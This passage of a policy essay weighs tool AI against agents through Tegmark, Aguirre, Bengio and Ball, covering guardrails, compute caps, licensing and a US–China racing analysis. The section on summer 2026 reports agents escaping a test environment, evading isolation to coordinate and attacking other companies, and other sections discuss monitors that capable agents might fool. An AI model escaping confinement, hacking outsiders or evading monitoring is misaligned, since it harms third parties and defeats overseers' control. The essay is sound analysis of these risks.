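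The Scientist AI proposal also partly addresses the economic argument. A Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for agents, estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. It would do this at machine speed, without waiting for a human. But agents would still be widespread under this approach. The guardrail would help only if their owners installed it and its estimates stayed accurate when a capable agent looked for errors to exploit.

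*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026) proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous despite its guardrails. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare before training starts, and training never directly rewards them. This is close to the guarantee Aguirre asks for, a probability with a reason to believe it. However, the proof depends on assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are, and someone would have to show that these hold for a real, highly capable system.

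Bengio also states that the guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent. If the mathematics applies, it would prevent a tool from developing goals of its own, but it wouldn't solve Leake's problem of people using a good tool to build something worse.

### Agents in 2026

Gwern's economic prediction has largely come true. Companies sell their leading models as agents, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some people who fear the consequences sell them too. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. He warned that unless companies put more work into safeguards, large groups of agents could be able to seize control of the internet within a year, and perhaps within six months.

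The popularity of agents is much weaker evidence on whether the argument about learning is right. Suppose a laboratory could learn as much with half the computing power by letting a model choose its experiments. A laboratory that insisted on letting people choose would spend twice as much on computing for the same knowledge. If the experiments were in AI research, it would also fall behind in building the next model.

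Such a model could still work much like Karnofsky's tool. It would propose experiments, and a researcher could approve each one before it ran. This would cause some delay but keep the full reduction in computation. But the model might have to acquire its judgement in training by trying things and finding out what worked. People would then need an agent to make the model, even if they could use the finished model as a tool.

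### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Is AI getting out of control?* (Chua, 2026) describes this as the first publicly known case of AI agents breaking out and conducting a fully automated attack in the real world. METR, an independent AI evaluator, found that more than 1,200 agents were involved and that 700 took part directly. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged over 70,000 files and messages. OpenAI discovered a breach on 6 July, and two days later the agents could communicate again.

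The incident should worry anyone who designs composite systems, because such systems are safe only while people can monitor how their parts communicate. OpenAI's agents were far more capable than the parts Aguirre has in mind, so the incident doesn't refute his design, but it is a good reason to keep the parts weak.

Veiga reports that Anthropic also said in July that its models had acted on their own. It disclosed hacking by Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

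### Rogue AI or human error?

Tegmark debated the OpenAI incident that autumn with Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, in a New York Post video. According to Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, Tegmark considered it a case of rogue AI, while Etzioni attributed it to human error. Etzioni's view fits what he has argued for years. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him saying that the dystopian picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared an AI with its own purposes to a calculator that starts making its own calculations.

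The OpenAI case gives him some support, because people had meant to isolate the agents and had failed. But human error doesn't rule out rogue AI. Veiga uses "rogue" for an agent that goes beyond its assigned task, and a careless engineer can give an agent the chance to do that. The comparison with a calculator has also become less convincing, because a calculator connected to the internet by mistake doesn't attack a company.

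Who was to blame matters little to Tegmark's argument, because he defines a tool by whether people can control it, and people make mistakes. If an engineer's ordinary mistake can let a system attack a stranger, nobody controls that system. Aviation regulators similarly expect aircraft to tolerate some pilot error.

Tegmark and Etzioni agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. The access rule would do some good because it limits the damage, whether the model or a careless engineer causes it. It also resembles Aguirre's demand for guaranteed limits on what a system can do. But much of an agent's value to buyers depends on access. An assistant can't book your holiday if it can't read your calendar or use your credit card, so the commercial pressure that Gwern described will push companies to interpret "need" generously.

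### A new species

In October 2026 Tegmark also gave an interview to Brian Keating, a physicist who makes popular science videos. According to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), a report in Ukrainian, he said people should think of superintelligent AI as a new biological species and not just as a tool. He described a species as something that can preserve its complexity and make copies of itself, and pointed out that AI can copy itself. Robots that surpassed people in intelligence and physical ability could clear land, build factories and make more robots.

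Such a species could harm us without hating us. Tegmark observed that people keep horses, which they find useful or like, but destroy ants that get in their way. If the robots decided to cover California with data centres, residents who defended their homes would be in the robots' way.

Tegmark, the leading advocate of tool AI, was talking about superintelligence when he said that AI will not be a tool. He has never counted superintelligence as a tool unless somebody can control it. His comparison to a new species wasn't new, since Bengio and colleagues had already named him in 2025, along with Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, among those who liken uncontrolled superhuman agents to one. The remark restates his case more vividly but not very precisely. The danger in his story comes from the robots' superior intelligence and from goals that conflict with ours, not from their ability to persist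 and copy themselves, which computer viruses share.

To show what he meant, Tegmark pointed to the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which he said had discovered one another, cooperated, suspected each other of cheating and got into conflicts. Those agents were not superintelligent, and a company was already running them in the summer of 2026. If they are early members of the new species, then keeping AI a tool would require companies to withdraw or restrict some of the agents they already have, in addition to a decision not to build AGI.

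## Safety standards, a ban on AGI and the race with China

Tegmark doesn't expect companies to restrict their agents voluntarily while customers keep paying for them. He wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate medicines and aircraft, and he thinks each country has enough reason to do so without waiting for a treaty.

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark proposes national safety standards in tiers. Regulators would ask little of a harmless AI tool and a great deal of a dangerous one, just as they barely regulate hammers but tightly control fentanyl. Companies would have to show that their products were safe enough, and in the top tier they would have to quantify the risk. Tegmark says that a jet engine is approved only if it fails less than once in a million hours (0.0001% per hour), and a nuclear reactor only if the risk of a meltdown is below 0.0001% per year. (In a podcast debate a year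 later, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he gave the reactor limit as one in 10,000 years, a hundred times looser.) AGI would need the same kind of guarantee. Most safety standards govern sales, but Tegmark would apply this one to development too, as governments do with research that could start a pandemic.

### Aguirre's limits on computation

Aguirre proposes more detailed rules in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Companies would have to report the computation behind any model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train or runs at more than 10^18 operations per second. Nobody would be allowed to train a model with more than 10^27 operations or run one at more than 10^20 operations per second. By Aguirre's conversion, the speed limit equals about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training limit in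 116 days.

The training cap was above every model that existed when Aguirre wrote, and a hundred times the limit he had proposed in 2023. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so outsiders can't say exactly which 2026 models exceed the cap, but the leading companies clearly have the computing power to train one that does. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would expand to a million of Google's AI chips, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. If each is about as fast as an H100, a quarter of them working at a third of full speed would reach the cap in under five months.

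Aguirre's method of counting makes the cap stricter than it looks. He counts data preparation and all later fine-tuning, and if a company trains a model on the output of a larger one, he counts the larger model's training too. The biggest models of 2026 are therefore probably near or above the cap, and a government that adopted his figure now might have to order companies to withdraw them.

The cap would also become less effective as programmers found ways to get the same performance from less computation. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five years 10^25 operations would do what had taken 10^27 at the start. He would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate, and concedes that computation might one day stop being a useful measure.

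Because regulation is slow (the EU's AI Act came into force about three and a half years after it was proposed), Aguirre would first change the law on liability. The makers of a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent would be responsible for any harm it did, even if no one could show that they had been careless. Aguirre compares AGI to a pet tiger, and the law already holds owners of wild animals liable in this way. Everyone involved in making the system would share the liability, and executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or provably safe.

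Licensing would come next, under a scheme set out in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*. A company could train a system that was strong in one of the three properties without asking permission. If the system was strong in two, the company would have to register it and submit a safety case before release. If it was strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training began, and the finished system would need a kill switch that nobody could remove. Aguirre would ban outright only models that exceed the caps, so a company could in principle get a licence for AGI.

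The appendixes count a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks without significant human oversight, and as strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. A general system must match them across a broad range of tasks. The best agents of 2026 are certainly general and arguably meet both tests. If they do, Aguirre's table would classify them as AGI, and their makers would have needed permission to train them.

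### AGI or only superintelligence?

In his 2024 essay, Tegmark proposed holding back AGI, but FLI's public campaigns have mostly focused on the more capable systems that would follow it. On its position page, the Future of Life Institute proposes a 15-year moratorium on "superhuman AGI or superintelligence", to be extended until developers can offer provable guarantees of safety. In October 2025 FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence, which doesn't mention AGI or a 15-year period. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* quotes the statement's definition of superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". More than 50,000 people signed the statement,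 including five Nobel laureates.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats this ban. FLI launched it in March with a coalition of labour unions, religious groups, conservatives and progressives, as Hardin (2026) reported in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. Some of its 33 principles also apply to systems well short of superintelligence. They would require that operators be able to shut down powerful systems promptly, and would prohibit designing AI that copies itself, improves itself autonomously or resists being shut down. Highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious" would need an independent review before development.

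Banning only superintelligence makes it easier to build a coalition, but it fits badly with Tegmark's argument. If AGI can soon improve itself into superintelligence, a law that permits AGI and bans only superintelligence takes effect very late. The clause on self-improvement solves much of this problem. FLI returned to the issue in September 2026, when heads of state jointly called for control of the most advanced models. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, replied for FLI that companies should limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

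FLI also polled 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that 69% agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence on the terms of the Statement, and 9% disagreed. Asked to choose between two visions, 80% preferred the one in which humans stay in charge and 10% the one with fast progress and light regulation. The wording probably raised support for the first vision, which also promised protection for children, strong privacy and accountable companies, while the second offered little that a voter might want in exchange. The poll is good evidence that Americans like the idea of a ban, but it doesn't show what they would give up for one.

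### What would count as a guarantee?

Engine makers can learn much of what they need to know from engines in use. By a standard rule, it takes about three million hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million hours. A thousand engines flying ten hours a day would reach that total in ten months. Nobody can measure the risk of losing control of an AI system this way, because the first failure might be irreversible, and a capable system may behave differently when it recognises a test.

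Reactors are a better comparison. Engineers can't run one for a million years to see how often it melts down, so they calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. They can do this because they know how the parts work together, which nobody knows for a large neural network. Tegmark made this point at a Capitol Hill discussion in spring 2026, which Pekingnology transcribed in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He had worked for years on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, and had decided to stop. He said people were much closer to building systems they could lose control of than to understanding any of them. If he is right, no company could meet his standard for a powerful general system soon, and the approval process would in effect be a ban.

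In the podcast debate, Tegmark described an estimate he had made with three graduate students of how often people would lose control if they relied on a popular method in which AI systems help to supervise stronger ones. In their most optimistic scenario, the method failed 92% of the time. Regulators could ask companies for calculations like this. But Tegmark's calculation covers only one method, so it gives limited support to his broader estimate that, without regulation, the chance of losing control is over 90%.

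Formal proof would give a stronger guarantee. So far it works only for short programs, but AI is making proofs much easier to write. The skill used to settle the invariant subspace problem should also help engineers verify longer programs, such as the software that confines an AI system during a test.

Critics think the harder problem is deciding what to prove. An engineer might prove that a laboratory's software never orders a DNA sequence from a given list. But nobody can prove that it never orders anything dangerous, because biologists have no formal definition of "dangerous". Any proof about the physical world also relies on a model of that world, which may be wrong. Better tools for writing proofs don't solve either problem. For now, formal proof can guarantee that some of the barriers around an AI system hold, but not that everything the system is allowed to do is safe.

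At the Capitol Hill event, Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, cited the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to argue that it may be impossible to prove mathematically that an AI is 100% safe. Their results do rule out a single method that can determine whether any given program is safe. But engineers can write a particular program so that they can verify it, and Tegmark asks for a low probability of failure rather than certainty.

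### Dean Ball's objections

Tegmark's opponent in the debate was Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball thinks that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems people want. He imagined a system that had solved the open problems in mathematics, reasoned about law better than anyone and sped up AI research. He expected such a system to exist by about 2030 and not to pose the dangers Tegmark fears. He said that in practice a ban would mean lawmakers allowing GPT-6 but prohibiting GPT-7 because it seemed too scary.

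Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It would list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the government, and a company would have to show that its product wouldn't cause them.

Ball answered that aviation regulators ask for positive facts about a plane's parts, such as what a turbine blade is made of, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. He doubted that anyone could state such facts about a system that does almost everything. Tegmark said that the government only needs to know the overall result, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and can let companies decide how to achieve it. Ball has the stronger argument here, because nobody yet knows how to calculate that result for a general AI system, though Tegmark sees that as a reason not to approve one.

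Ball also worried that people whose jobs and businesses are threatened by AI could press a regulator to block useful products. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that their system won't overthrow the US government. Ball also feared that a ban would create a monopoly. He argued that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, so governments would let some approved group do it, and that group could become dangerously powerful.

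Ball would rather let courts deal with harms as they occur and let standards develop from experience. Where AI creates a specific danger, he would regulate the physical bottleneck, for instance by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. Tegmark thinks learning from mistakes worked for cars but wouldn't work for hydrogen bombs, and he asked whom a company would pay if everyone were dead. Ball conceded that liability works badly for extreme risks, but he put the probability of this risk at around 0.01%. He later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot.

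Events since then have given each of them some support. AI has solved famous mathematical problems well before 2030, and no catastrophe has followed. But Ball also said that the leading companies wouldn't release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. That is less reassuring after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company from inside a test environment, because good judgement about releases can't prevent an accident during testing.

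### Is it a suicide race?

A country might accept all of this and still fear that a rival will get to AGI first. Under Amodei's entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that cooperated. Tegmark replies that this "virtually guarantees" that China will race as well, and that both sides will then neglect safety. He concludes that the only winning move in such a suicide race is not to play. One reader objected that the winning move is "agreement" rather than not playing.

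An example with invented numbers, not Tegmark's or Amodei's, shows why the difference matters. Suppose two countries each get 10 if both hold back. If at least one races and people keep control of the AI, the winner gets 15 and the loser 3. If people lose control, both get 0. The chance of losing control is *p* if one country races and *q* if both do. A country that races alone wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. On average, then, a lone racer gets 15(1 − *p*) and its rival gets 3(1 − *p*). If both race, each gets 9(1 − *q*) on average.

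| Risk of losing control | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.3 | hold back 10, race 12 | hold back 2.4, race 6.3 |
| *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.6 | hold back 10, race 7.5 | hold back 1.5, race 3.6 |
| *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.9 | hold back 10, race 7.5 | hold back 1.5, race 0.9 |

With the lowest risks, racing is better for a country whatever its rival does, although both countries end up with 6.3 instead of 10. An agreement would need penalties, because each side would gain by cheating. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.6, a country does best by doing what its rival does, so it should hold back only if it is at least 46% sure that the rival will. Countries that distrust each other therefore need a verified agreement. The only case in which holding back is better whatever the rival does is *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.9.

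Tegmark says that the United States and China would adopt safety standards "purely out of national self-interest", each on its own. They would adopt standards that hold back AGI this way only in the last row. That row's condition is demanding, because a second racer must cut the chance of keeping control to less than a third of what it is with one racer. Even if a single racer would lose control 90% of the time, *q* would have to be above roughly 97%. Tegmark also claims that an American race virtually guarantees a Chinese one. This fits the other two rows but not the last, where China would do better to hold back even if America raced. Amodei could accept the whole table and believe that the risks are low enough for the first row.

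Aguirre's plan suits the middle row. The United States would pause the largest training runs but might resume them if other countries refused to follow. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and others, with an agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. The agency could monitor chips, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Each chip can hold a secret key for signing messages, which would help to locate it. If a chip answers a request with a signed message within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the sender, since no signal travels faster than light.

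### What China wants

Tegmark believes that the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. Part of his evidence in the debate was an anecdote from Elon Musk, who had told him about warning senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would run China in their place. Tegmark said that China introduced its first AI regulations within a month of the warning. But China had already regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, so the warning can't explain why China began regulating AI.

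The Capitol Hill event provides better evidence. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, took part. Zeng said they had both signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu signed it too. Xue called for the two countries to develop safety standards together. But he described China's approach as a balance between innovation and safety, with voluntary commitments from companies and rules that officials update as they learn. He didn't mention a limit on training or a plan to hold back AGI.

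Two scholars can't commit their government, and American officials were discouraging. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. The evidence from China suggests that some influential people there would welcome an agreement. It is much weaker evidence that China would hold back alone, as Tegmark's appeal to self-interest requires.

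### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a state can act. On the 12th it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

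Access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that an executive order from earlier that month had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

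The episode undermines the claim that governments are too slow or too weak to stop a leading AI company. Officials used existing export controls to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people (Anthropic's figure), and the company obeyed the same day. This resembles the first step of Aguirre's plan, in which the US executive acts on grounds of national security. But his plan would restrict training, while the order restricted who could use the models, so Anthropic could have kept building a more powerful model throughout those weeks. The order also did not bind Chinese developers.

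The government also did not apply anything like Tegmark's standards. It named no acceptable level of risk, so no company could know what it had to prove. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball works, complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Secret requirements also make it easier for a president to favour friends and punish enemies, which is close to what Ball had feared from licensing.

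Anthropic objected to the process but agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with transparent and fair procedures. Some legislators want to go further, and by September 2026 there were bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. That month Tegmark was still asking for an "FDA for AI", according to Cirrone (2026) in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*.
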